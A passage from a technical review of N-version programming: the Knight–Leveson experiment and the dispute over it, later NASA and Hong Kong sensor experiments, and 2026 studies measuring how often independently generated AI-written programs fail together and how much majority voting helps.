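The shared faults were generally more obscure. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when they should have compared the angles. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, because between 0 and 180 degrees a larger angle always has a smaller cosine. But the cosine hardly changes near 180 degrees, so different angles can have the same cosine after rounding. To six digits, 180 degrees is 3.14159 radians. An angle of 3.14109 radians is about 0.03 degrees smaller, but both cosines round to −1.00000. Two of the 15 conditions depend on this kind of comparison.

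ORA's researchers doubted that this was a fault. A program that works out the angle between three points normally has to calculate its cosine first, and they saw no reason why converting the cosine into an angle should be more accurate. Their doubt makes little difference to the main result, because although the cosine fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, according to Knight and Leveson it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

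Another shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points. The angle is 0 degrees if that point is at the end of the line, because the other two lie in the same direction, and 180 degrees if it is in the middle, because they lie in opposite directions. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, because the rest of the code was different. But the first program failed every time the second did. If the failures had been independent, the chance of even one shared failure in a million tests would have been less than 1%.

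### How different mistakes cause the same failures

In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures of every version to the faults that caused them. In some cases the programmers had made equivalent logical errors, which suggests that parts of the problem were harder than others. In other cases the errors looked unrelated, but the failures were still correlated.

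The second finding puzzled Knight and Leveson at first, since some of the faults were in completely different parts of the programs. An input takes a particular path through a program, and the program fails if the calculation along that path is wrong for that input. Knight and Leveson came to think that the relationship lay in what the paths compute, not in the faulty statements themselves. If a special kind of input needs careful treatment at several points in the task, one programmer may mishandle it at one point and another programmer at a different point, and both programs can then fail on the same input.

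A hypothetical pair of programs for the interceptor task shows how this can happen. One programmer forgets the 180-degree case when checking whether three points lie on a line. The other handles that case correctly but makes a mistake in a different condition, which checks whether three points fit inside a circle. This programmer calculates the radius as abc/4A, where a, b and c are the side lengths of the triangle and A is its area. If the points lie on a line, the area is zero and the program divides by zero. The faulty code is different in each program, but both can fail when one point lies on the line between two others.

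Inputs close to such special cases also cause trouble. If two of the three points almost coincide, for example, a tiny rounding error can completely change the angle the three points form. ORA's researchers expected many failures on inputs of this kind. They also thought that clearer instructions about such inputs in the specification, and some training in numerical programming, would have prevented most of the real shared faults.

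Some of the failures formed blocks in the input space. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes maps of these blocks for faults from the experiment, made by varying two coordinates of the radar points and holding everything else fixed. Inside a block, the program failed at every point tested. One block covered more than a billion times the area of another. A fault with a tiny block may never show up in testing, and two unrelated faults will cause coincident failures wherever their blocks overlap.

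Unrelated errors also caused coincident failures in a later set of 20 programs, according to *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*.

Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes to the way the students worked would not have done much to prevent correlated failures. They based this judgement on the nature of the faults. The experiment did not compare different development methods, although the mix of universities, computers and compilers gives their conclusion some support.

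### What Knight and Leveson concluded

Knight and Leveson formally concluded only that, for this problem, the programs did not fail independently, and that a model based on independent failures could be rejected at the 99% level. They did not know whether the result would extend to other programs, and they called for more experiments. They also pointed out that their programs, at 327 to 1,004 lines, were comparable only to small pieces of a large system.

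Knight and Leveson argued that N-version programming may improve reliability less than the independence formula predicts. They did not conclude that it fails to improve reliability, and their own data show that it does. They suggested that a project could still reach its target by using more versions, and could work out how many with Eckhardt and Lee's model instead of the independence formula.

In a manuscript of the paper, Knight and Leveson recommended holding off on N-version programming in crucial systems, where failure could endanger lives, until there was more evidence. In the published version, they limited this advice to systems whose reliability analysis assumes independence. They added in a later reply that N-version programming would not be their first choice for improving safety, and that nobody had shown it could achieve the failure rate expected of critical aircraft systems,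 one failure in a billion hours of flight.

The experiment did not establish why so many faults were shared. The hard parts of a problem may lead different programmers to make the same errors. Another possibility is that programmers also make many unique errors, but compilers and testing catch more of those than of the shared ones. Knight and Leveson thought a flawed specification was an unlikely cause, because they had revised theirs after the earlier experiment and found no ambiguity in it that explained the shared faults.

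They proposed adopting a practice from hardware engineers, who look for ways in which separate designs could all fail together and change the designs accordingly, rather than assuming that the designs will have different weaknesses. Supporters of N-version programming responded that a stricter development process would have removed most of the faults. Researchers still use the experiment as a model, and in 2026 some repeated it with programs written by AI, as The Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) describes.

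## The dispute over the experiment and later tests with human programmers

Most of the criticism of the Knight–Leveson experiment came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a careless imitation of the method. Knight and Leveson answered the criticisms point by point in a 1990 paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, and complained that the attacks had gone on for nearly five years without any appearing in a refereed journal.

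### The objections

Avizienis described N-version programming as a rigorous process, with written rules of isolation and a coordinating team that handles all communication. He saw no record of these in Knight and Leveson's papers and concluded that their numbers measured only a "casual programming process". He also objected to the word "experiment", because it implies that others could repeat the procedure. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method as Avizienis defined it in 1977 and 1985. Some of their programmers were 3,000 miles apart and had never heard of each other. They had also published their specification and their rules for communication, so anyone could repeat the work.

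The critics also objected to the use of students working on a class project. In UCLA's own experiment with Honeywell, six two-person teams wrote an automatic landing program for an airliner, each in a different programming language. Those programmers were also students, but they worked full time for 12 weeks in the summer and received a salary. Knight and Leveson could not see why these conditions would stop people from making similar errors. They agreed that professionals might produce different results, but thought students' mistakes might well be more random, which would make coincident failures rarer in students' programs than in professionals'.

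The Shape of Code also suggests that using students may have raised the failure rate in 1986, since later studies with human programmers had much lower rates. But the two later experiments on an aircraft sensor task described below, which also used students, had higher average failure rates than the 0.0007 that Knight and Leveson measured.

Avizienis and Lyu thought the interceptor problem was too small to allow much diversity. Its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 for UCLA's landing program. Knight and Leveson answered that both programs were tiny by industrial standards, where even a medium-sized program has at least 50,000 lines. They had deliberately kept their specification short by leaving out how to solve the problem. The UCLA specification prescribed algorithms for basic operations and required the programs to output intermediate results at fixed points so that a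 voter could compare them. It also let the system repair a failed version by copying values from the others, which works only if all the versions store the same internal variables. Knight and Leveson thought these rules left the six programs with nearly identical designs.

This reply shows a conflict within the method. Avizienis wanted specifications to avoid telling programmers how to do the job, but frequent voting and repair require the versions to have a common structure.

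Joseph called 200 acceptance tests far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedure would be inadequate for a system on which lives depend, but they had meant the tests only to screen programs for the experiment. They doubted that more testing would have removed the shared faults in particular, because people who write tests may overlook the same cases as people who write programs. In a study of eight versions of another program, Timothy Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures.

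Joseph also disputed the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as failing whenever two versions were wrong, but he argued that it gives a wrong result only if their wrong outputs are similar. They replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed, since otherwise a program that stopped every time it ran would count as perfectly reliable.

Kelly objected more narrowly to the voting method. When all 241 results are compared as a single block, two programs can be counted as failing together even if they are wrong about different entries. Voting on each entry separately might still get every one right. Knight and Leveson reported that a new analysis with entry-by-entry voting gave identical results.

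### Identical faults and coincident failures

The UCLA group's main evidence was its own experiment, in which the programmers removed 82 faults from the six versions before acceptance. Only one pair of these faults was identical. Later tests uncovered five more faults, including another identical pair, and inspection of the code found six more, all different. Avizienis and Lyu took this to contradict Knight and Leveson's results.

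But these figures count faults, and independence is a property of failures. A voter compares only outputs, so two wrong outputs on the same input affect the vote in the same way whether or not the programmers made the same mistake. In the interceptor programs, unrelated mistakes often caused joint failures, while the shared cosine fault hardly ever did.

Knight and Leveson found no statistical test of independence in the publications on the UCLA experiment, which also did not report failure rates. The two experiments therefore did not disagree about independence. Their fault counts were also similar, with an average of 1.8 per accepted version at UCLA and 1.6 per interceptor program.

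Avizienis thought it was too early to focus on numerical results. His group had played down reliability predictions because any one experiment reflects the process, specification and programmers of its time, and the process was still changing. This is a fair reason not to apply Knight and Leveson's numbers to other projects. But Knight and Leveson pointed out that he did not think it was too early to use the method in airliners.

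### Hidden errors

The interceptor task itself may have exaggerated the correlation. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a mechanism called error masking, which researchers discovered in a follow-up to a project on nuclear reactor protection software. If a program outputs "true" when any of several conditions is true, a mistake that turns one condition from false to true affects the output only when all the others are false.

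Suppose the other conditions are all false on 1% of inputs, and two programs each get their own condition wrong on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. Each program then gives a wrong output on 0.1% of inputs. Both are wrong on 1% × 10% × 10%, or 0.01%, which is a hundred times the 0.0001% that the formula for independent failures gives. The failures coincide this often because the internal errors, though independent, can affect the output only on the same 1% of inputs.

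Many of the interceptor conditions work like this, because they are true if any group of radar points satisfies them. Bishop estimates that masking could raise the number of coincident failures in this task by one or two orders of magnitude, and suggests that the task may be close to a worst case. That increase could account for the tenfold excess that Knight and Leveson observed. Coincident failures make the vote less reliable to the same degree whatever their cause, but a task with less masking might show less correlation.

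### The NASA experiment

NASA's next experiment used a task with little scope for masking. It also brought the two sides of the dispute together, as Knight and Kelly both helped write the resulting paper. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) studied 20 versions of an aerospace program, developed and certified by sixty programmers at four universities.

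The program estimates a vehicle's acceleration from eight sensors, mounted in pairs on the four faces of a half-octahedron. It must also detect any broken sensor and leave it out of the calculation. Graduate students wrote the versions in Pascal over ten weeks in 1985. They worked in twenty teams of two and asked more than 200 questions about the specification, according to *Development of N-version software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance*. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) reports that the programs went through 75 acceptance tests and 1,196 certification tests, then more than 900,000 tests that simulated use.

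Knight and Leveson report that a single version failed on an average of 0.6% of inputs and a vote among three versions failed on 0.02%, and that the NASA group rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. The programmers had followed a method close to UCLA's, so the result weakens the claim that a more formal process makes failures independent.

The gain from voting depended heavily on the state of the sensors. The failure rates in the next table come from Littlewood and colleagues. The last column shows the result of applying the formula for independent failures to the average failure rate of a single version.

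| Sensors already broken | Another breaks during the run | One version: failures per million | Three versions voting | Gain from voting | Vote predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 73 | 17 | 4 times | 0.02 |
| 0 | yes | 472 | 140 | 3 times | 0.7 |
| 1 | no | 38 | 18 | 2 times | 0.004 |
| 1 | yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times | 122 |
| 2 | no | 83 | 17 | 5 times | 0.02 |
| 2 | yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times | 2,460 |

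When no further sensor broke, the vote failed hundreds or thousands of times more often than the formula predicts. In the two states with the most failures, it failed about as often as predicted. This doesn't show that the versions were independent in those states, because the formula assumes they were all equally reliable. If one bad version causes most of the failures and the others usually outvote it, the correct prediction is lower than the formula's. Cai and colleagues report that a single fault in one version caused more than half of all the failures.

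Any overall average depends on how much weight each state gets, which may be why published figures differ. Knight and Leveson's two averages imply a 30-fold gain, but Bishop puts the gain at only four-fold. He adds that 60–80% of the possible sets of three, depending on the state, masked every failure, but about a tenth reduced failures by 20% or less.

In one of the shared mistakes, programmers mishandled the same case with quite different code. To find a broken sensor, the programs compared readings between each pair of faces, six comparisons in all. A bad face should push the three comparisons that involve it outside the permitted range, but sometimes a fourth comparison, between two good faces, also fell outside it. Five versions from three universities mishandled this case, according to *Software reliability experiments data analysis and investigation*. Two declared that the whole system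 had failed, two did not look for the bad sensor, and the fifth searched in a way that missed some combinations.

*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* gives some support to the critics' emphasis on specifications and testing. System tests of 20 equivalent programs revealed 61 distinct faults, of which fewer than 12% were positively correlated. One shared fault affected 14 programs, but most shared faults were trivial and easy to find with proper testing. Only two were difficult, and both came from ambiguities in the specification.

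### The same task 17 years later

In 2002, 34 teams at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote programs for the same sensor task. Each team of four undergraduates worked in C for 12 weeks from a corrected specification. Their programs had to pass about 1,200 tests, and Cai and colleagues then ran them on 100,000 random inputs. Thirty versions never failed. The other four failed 2, 618, 1,351 and 2,760 times, for an average failure rate of 0.0014 across all 34.

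Two versions failed together on 57 inputs, and no input caused three to fail. That total is close to the 62 or so shared failures expected from the individual failure rates if the versions failed independently. But one pair shared 25 failures when about 8 were expected, and another shared none when about 17 were expected. All 57 shared failures involved the same badly written version, which contained answers its programmers had typed in to suit particular tests.

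Cai and colleagues conclude that three versions are 900 to 20,000 times more reliable than one. That estimate is too high because their calculation counts each failing pair in only one set of three, although the pair belongs to 32 sets, one for each remaining version. With that correction, a vote among three versions fails about three times in a million, roughly 460 times less often than a single version. The gain is still far larger than in the earlier experiments.

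They credit the improvement to a stable specification, a better-controlled process and better training in programming. Any of these may have helped, but they all changed at once, along with the programming language and team size. With only four faulty versions, removing one can change the result completely.

### Programs from an online judge

Each of these experiments covered a single problem. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) drew many more from a programming website called the Online Judge. The site publishes problems, runs the solutions people around the world submit, and tells them whether their programs are correct. It had collected more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 problems.

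Van der Meulen wrote software that compiled the programs for a problem, ran them on a set of usually 2,500 or 10,000 inputs, and recorded which inputs made each program fail. With so many programs, he could estimate the difficulty function directly. He could also form pools of programs that differed in reliability and calculate how much a second version would help in each pool.

He considered pairs in which a disagreement raises an alarm, so a failure goes undetected only if both programs are wrong. The gain from the second program is the failure rate of one program divided by the rate at which both fail, which equals one divided by the chance that the second program fails on an input where the first has failed. If failures are independent, that chance is the second program's own failure rate, so the gain should keep growing as the programs improve. It would be 10 for programs that fail on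 one input in 10 and 10,000 for programs that fail on one in 10,000.

Van der Meulen found that unreliable programs failed almost independently. For reliable programs, adding a second version reduced undetected failures by a factor of about 100 on average. Typically, then, when one reliable program fails, the other also fails about 1% of the time, even if its overall failure rate is far lower. This gain is valuable, but much smaller than it would be if the programs failed independently.

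One would expect this if poor programs mostly contain varied mistakes and good ones fail mainly on the few inputs that are hard for everyone. However, the programs were small, and van der Meulen had no control over who wrote them or how. Programmers could also keep resubmitting until the site accepted their work, which is not how most software is debugged.

### Several ordinary versions or one good one

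Les Hatton argued in IEEE Software in 1997 that N-version programming can be worthwhile even if failures are correlated. A company can spend its money on three versions of ordinary quality or on one of exceptional quality. Voting among three versions made failures 19 times rarer on average for the interceptor programs, so a single version would have to be 19 times more reliable than an ordinary one to match that result. Hatton doubted that even the best development methods could achieve that much improvement. He also expected the advantage of voting to grow as companies aimed for higher reliability.

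Bev Littlewood, Peter Popov and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London questioned that last step. They explained that Hatton's argument requires the gain from voting to increase as the versions get better, even if more slowly than it would with independent failures. They tested this on the interceptor programs by removing the worst versions to imitate a better development process, and the best ones to imitate a worse process. The results broadly supported Hatton. The gain fell from 15-fold with only the six perfect programs removed to 8-fold after they also removed the next 12 best.

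The NASA data showed the opposite trend. The gain was two- to five-fold in the four sensor states where a single version was most reliable, and 12-fold and 64-fold in the other two. With a gain of two, a company could do just as well by halving the failure rate of a single version as by paying for three. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledged that neither experiment was designed to measure this trend. But their models also allowed the dependence between versions to increase or decrease as reliability improves, so they concluded that nobody can assume Hatton's advice holds for a particular project.

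Bishop also argues for using several good versions based on the chance that a program has no faults at all. If each version has a 90% chance of being faultless, three versions have a 97.2% chance of including at least two faultless ones. The risk of a faulty majority is then 2.8%, compared with a 10% risk that a single version is faulty. If each version has only a 50% chance of being faultless, using three gives no benefit. The calculation pessimistically assumes that faulty versions always fail together, but it also assumes that developing more versions doesn't lower the quality of each one. A company that spent its whole budget on one program might raise that program's chance of being faultless above 90%.

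### Failure rates too low to test

Littlewood and colleagues note that the usual limit for flight control systems, one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, is far stricter than the targets for many safety systems that act only when something else has gone wrong. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, asked whether any amount of testing could show that software meets the flight control limit.

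A system that fails on average once in ten billion hours would take more than a million years to produce a single failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. N-version programming seems to avoid the need for such long tests. Suppose that three versions each fail once in a million runs and that the program runs once a second. If failures are independent, the chance that two or more versions fail on a given run is about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or three in a trillion. Over the 3,600 runs in an hour, the chance is about one in a hundred million. Engineers could then test each version to one failure in a million runs and calculate how often two or more would fail together.

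If the versions don't fail independently, the same three failure rates are consistent with any chance of system failure from zero to about 1% per hour, so someone has to measure how often the versions fail together. But the system fails at least as often as any two of its versions fail together. For the system to fail less than once in a billion hours, every pair must also fail together less often than that, and showing this takes as long as testing the whole system.

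A long test with no coincident failures does not show that versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. Two independent versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose that coincident failures actually happen once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would then have about a 92% chance of finding none. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

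To solve the problem, a better model of correlated failures would have to predict the joint failure rate from quantities that are easy to measure. Butler and Finelli argue that such a model would have to come from experiments, because no law of nature determines how often programmers share mistakes. Those experiments would need programs that fail often enough to observe, and nobody could check whether the model also holds for programs that almost never fail.

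### What experiments with programmers can establish

By Butler and Finelli's argument, an experiment on independence has three possible outcomes. It can show that programs that fail fairly often do not fail independently, as the Knight–Leveson and NASA experiments did. It can find that such programs do fail independently, as van der Meulen did for unreliable ones. Or it can test very reliable programs, record no coincident failures and be too short to settle the question. An engineer can therefore use an experiment to reject a formula that assumes independence, but not to certify an aircraft with that formula.

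Experiments can also measure the benefit of voting at ordinary levels of reliability, though the results vary widely. Adding programs to an experiment gives a more accurate figure for that task but reveals little about other tasks, because even 27 versions of one program cover only one programming problem. The online judge covers many problems, but its programs are small and the conditions are uncontrolled.

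An experiment could test whether UCLA's stricter process reduces correlation by having some teams use it and others work normally on the same task. Knight and Leveson asked for such a comparison in 1990, when they knew of no data from one. The nearest evidence comes from a later experiment by Lyu and Yutao He, which used an improved version of the process to write a flight controller. Bishop reports that seven of the 12 versions had no known faults after the first acceptance test, and 11 had none after the second. Before the second test, voting among three versions reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 13, a smaller gain than for the interceptor programs. The process and the extra testing seem to have produced better programs, but without a comparison group it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

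Knight and Leveson also wanted researchers to compare N-version programming with spending the same money on better testing or on mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. They knew of only one study, Shimeall and Leveson's, that had compared it with any alternative. They warned that their own experiment may overstate the method's benefits, because they let their versions differ more than is usual in real systems or in the other studies.

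## The same test applied to programs written by AI

The work of writing extra versions has always limited N-version programming, because each one takes about as much work as the first. AI removes most of that work. A coding agent, a language model with tools for writing, running and correcting programs, can turn a specification into a complete program, and asking ten agents is hardly more trouble than asking one. But the models behind the agents learned from much of the same text. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, posted to a system safety mailing list in June 2026, Thomas (2026) warned that different models might share weaknesses, as people who learned in the same way do. He hoped for more research before anyone relied on the method in safety systems. Several studies from 2026 now provide some.

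### The interceptor task again

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the Knight–Leveson experiment with coding agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They ran 23 models through five agent tools (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and asked each model to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Every agent received the 1986 specification, 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs and the function for comparing rounded numbers, but no advice on how to solve the problem.

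Forty-eight programs passed 200 acceptance tests. Of the other attempts, 12 produced no testable program, five produced a program that crashed at once, and four produced one that gave a wrong output. The Shape of Code points out that the agents had no chance to repair a program that failed the acceptance tests.

The 48 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. As in 1986, a program failed if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program. The reference was new, and Ron and colleagues checked it with 82 tests. Twenty-seven of the AI programs agreed with it on every input, so it is probably right, but a mistake it shared with all 27 would go unnoticed.

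Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance (z = 29.2).

Comparing this 3.7-fold excess with the tenfold excess in 1986 misleadingly makes the AI programs look less correlated than the students' programs. The count of 429 gives the same weight to an input on which two programs fail as to one on which 18 fail. One very bad Python program, which failed 10,469 times, also inflates the expected number. Nearly three-quarters of the 115 expected joint failures involve it. Without it, the formula would predict about 31, and the excess would be 14-fold.

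The results for separate languages give a better idea of what happened. Among the Python programs alone, two or more failed together on 419 inputs. The number was also 419 for Rust and for Pascal, where the formula predicts only five and three. (The Shape of Code gives slightly different counts, between 424 and 426.)

### The circle mistake

Most of the shared failures came from two of the 15 conditions. One is true if three radar points, separated by set numbers of other points, cannot all fit inside a circle of a given radius. The other combines the same check with one that uses a second radius.

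A program needs to find the smallest circle that encloses three points to decide whether they fit. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are the same if the triangle formed by the points has no angle above 90 degrees. Otherwise the circle through the points is too big, and it gets much bigger as the points get closer to lying on a line. For example, a circle of radius 5 encloses the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle through them has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, a program with this fault reports that the points don't fit.

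Such triangles are common, but the mistake caused few failures, probably because of the masking that Bishop described. A wrong answer about one group of three points matters only when all the other groups fit.

Ron and colleagues do not list which programs failed on which inputs, but the pattern can be inferred from their totals. Eighteen programs, eight in Rust and five each in Python and Pascal, appear to share the circle fault and to fail on the same 419 inputs. Sixteen of them fail on no other inputs. The other two, including the very bad Python program, have further faults. Two more programs share 10 failures, and one fails alone about 435 times. This inference should be checked against the failure records, but it reproduces the published average of 387 failures per program, the 429 coincident failures and the 121 pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same inputs.

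Using a different tool or language did little to prevent the mistake. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those made with the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those made with different tools and 55% of those written in different languages. Codex was the exception, since none of its 11 programs failed.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The circle conditions seem to be hard rather than ambiguous, since a question about whether points fit inside a circle has only one sensible reading, and the agents got the geometry wrong. Ron and colleagues did find one ambiguity. The specification doesn't settle whether a program should measure an angle on its inner side, up to 180 degrees, or on its outer side. Either choice works in exact arithmetic, but after rounding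 to six digits the two can give different answers when an angle is extremely close to the limit. Programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the outer side, and the reference program measured the inner side. This difference probably explains the 10 failures that two programs shared.

### Whether voting helped

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 sets of three programs. On average, a set failed 131 times in a million, compared with 387 for a single program. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The next table compares their results with the 1986 results. For the AI programs, the largest number that failed on one input and the chance in the next row come from the inferred pattern.

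| | Students' programs, 1986 | AI programs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million, one program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Predicted if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Most programs failing on one input | 8 | 18 |
| Chance that a particular program fails when another has failed | 1.8% | 14.7% |
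| Average failures per million, vote of three | 37 | 131 |

A single AI program failed about half as often as a single student program, but a vote among three AI programs failed three and a half times as often as a vote among three student programs. Voting cut the failure rate by a factor of 19 for the student programs in 1986, but only by a factor of three for the AI programs.

The inferred pattern explains why. A set of three loses the vote on the 419 inputs if at least two of its programs have the circle fault. The number of such sets is

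C(18, 2) × 30 + C(18, 3) = 4,590 + 816 = 5,406.

Another 46 sets contain both programs that share 10 failures. That leaves 11,844 sets with no failures, the number that Ron and colleagues report. The average also matches, since (5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99.

A single program failed 387 times on average. The circle fault caused 157 of these failures, and faults that very few programs share caused the other 230. Voting reduced the 230 almost to zero but the 157 only to 131. The circle fault is in 37.5% of the programs and determines the result of the vote in 31% of the sets.

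Most of the improvement therefore came from outvoting one very unreliable program. Without it, a single program would fail an average of 173 times in a million and a vote of three would fail 123 times, so voting would remove less than a third of the failures. Adding versions would help, because fewer than half of the programs have the fault, but only slowly, and five versions would still fail about 111 times in a million. To guarantee that programs with the fault are always outvoted, a system would need 37 of these programs, compared with 17 of the students'.

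Voting still gives some protection to a customer who cannot tell good programs from bad ones. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst set of three failed 419 times. The chance of getting no failures in a million inputs rose from 56% for one program to 68% for a set of three. A customer who chose Codex would have had no failures even without voting, but nobody could have been sure of that beforehand.

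### Failures on 224 contest problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Rodrigo Pato Nogueira and three colleagues tested many tasks instead of one. They asked twelve models to solve 224 programming contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. Each prompt either made a plain request, asked for step-by-step reasoning or asked for an unconventional solution. They generated five programs for each combination of problem, model, language and prompt style, about 200,000 in total.

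The 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests were discarded, much as an engineer would reject a version that fails its acceptance tests. Another 40% passed every test, and the remaining 19% passed the basic tests but failed at least one other. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and an average of about 21 tests of edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

To measure overlap, Nogueira and colleagues compared programs in pairs. If one program fails Fᵢ of T tests and another fails Fⱼ, and the failures fall on tests at random, the expected number of shared failures is E = FᵢFⱼ/T. With O for the observed number, the overlap score is

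Z = (O − E) / √V, where V = FᵢFⱼ(T − Fᵢ)(T − Fⱼ) / (T²(T − 1)).

Suppose two programs each fail three of ten tests. By chance, they would share 0.9 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7. If they fail the same three tests, Z is (3 − 0.9)/0.7 = 3. If they share one failure, Z is about 0.1, and if they share none, it is about −1.3. Because the expected overlap rises with the number of failures, failing often does not by itself produce a high Z.

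On ordinary tests, the average score was 2.04, and about 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than they would by chance. On edge cases, the average was 3.39 and the share was 72%.

Programs failed together more on edge cases than on ordinary tests, but the rise in score from 2.04 to 3.39 overstates the difference. The highest possible score, which two programs get when they fail exactly the same tests, is √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. That is 3 for ten tests but about 4.4 for 21. As a share of the highest possible score, overlap rose from roughly 68% to 77%.

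The expected overlap also assumes that all tests are equally hard. Nogueira and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, and they separated edge cases from ordinary tests partly to reduce its effect. But in Eckhardt and Lee's model, differences in difficulty are why programs fail together, so a score that includes those differences is the right measure for anyone planning to use a vote.

The choice of model had the largest effect on overlap. The overlap score for two programs from different models was on average 0.36 lower than for two from the same model on ordinary tests, and 0.78 lower on edge cases. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least overlap of any pair of models, with a score of 0.80. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, two of the weaker models, had a score of 2.40. Stronger models overlapped less with other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended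 to fail together.

Programming language had a smaller effect. Python programs had the most similar failures, scoring 2.34 among themselves and 1.88 when paired with Java programs. Prompt style made almost no difference, even when the models were asked for an unconventional solution.

### How much of the possible gain survived

Nogueira and colleagues then simulated majority votes among three and five programs. They counted a vote as reliable on a problem only if the majority was right on every test. To separate the benefit of voting from the quality of the programs, they defined *redundancy effectiveness* as

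(reliability of the vote − average reliability of its members) / (reliability expected if failures were independent − average reliability of its members).

If one of three programs is faulty and the other two are perfect, the vote is always right and the effectiveness is 1. If two of the three instead fail the same test out of 30, the members' average reliability is one third, because only one of them passes every test, and the vote's reliability is zero. With independent failures, the vote would have had about a 97% chance of passing all 30 tests. Voting therefore lowers reliability by 0.33 when it could have raised it by 0.63, and the effectiveness is −0.53. For a large group of sets, Nogueira and colleagues divide the sum of the actual gains by the sum of the possible gains.

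| Programs in the vote | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Voting thus achieved less than half of the gain that independent failures would allow, and only about a quarter when one model wrote all the versions. Going from three versions to five hardly changed the fraction. The model pair with the least overlap had the highest fraction, 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five. For one pair of weak models, Ministral 3 and the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder, the fraction was negative with five versions, so voting made results worse.

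In absolute terms, average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. The 0.88 is puzzling because the shares of discarded and fully correct programs imply that only about 68% of the retained programs passed every test. Nogueira and colleagues average over problems instead of programs, which may account for some of the difference. The effectiveness figures are probably a better guide than the absolute ones.

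No combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had a reliability of 0.98 alone. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1 mini, reached 0.97. When one model is much better than the rest, the weaker ones can overrule it in a vote. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) also found that a vote among three models did not clearly beat the best of them in a different kind of task, extracting hazard statements from web pages about chemicals.

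### One mistake behind many failures

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 partly correct programs for 15 of the problems. For one problem, a simple formula gives the answer, but many programs looped through every step and ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models never made the mistake.

On other problems, the programs failed in more varied ways. On one, which involved deciding whether values on a grid were connected, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns. But most of them made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of looking at how the values were arranged. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that varied failures can give an illusion of diversity.

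The 16 patterns still provide useful diversity for a vote, even if they all come from one misunderstanding. But that misunderstanding could make the programs fail together on inputs that the tests did not include.

### Pairing AI programs with human ones

In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) compared programs written by AI with programs written by people. They chose three problems from the Online Judge, the website that van der Meulen had used, and collected programs that people had submitted before AI coding became common. They then had each of 14 models write up to 2,000 programs per problem, in C, C++, Java and Pascal.

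Like van der Meulen, they measured the gain from adding a second program when the pair fails only if both programs fail. If failures were independent, programs that fail once in 100,000 runs would have a gain of 100,000. At that failure rate, two AI-written programs had a gain of 1,206 on one problem and 119 on another, while two human-written programs had gains of 2,093 and 212.

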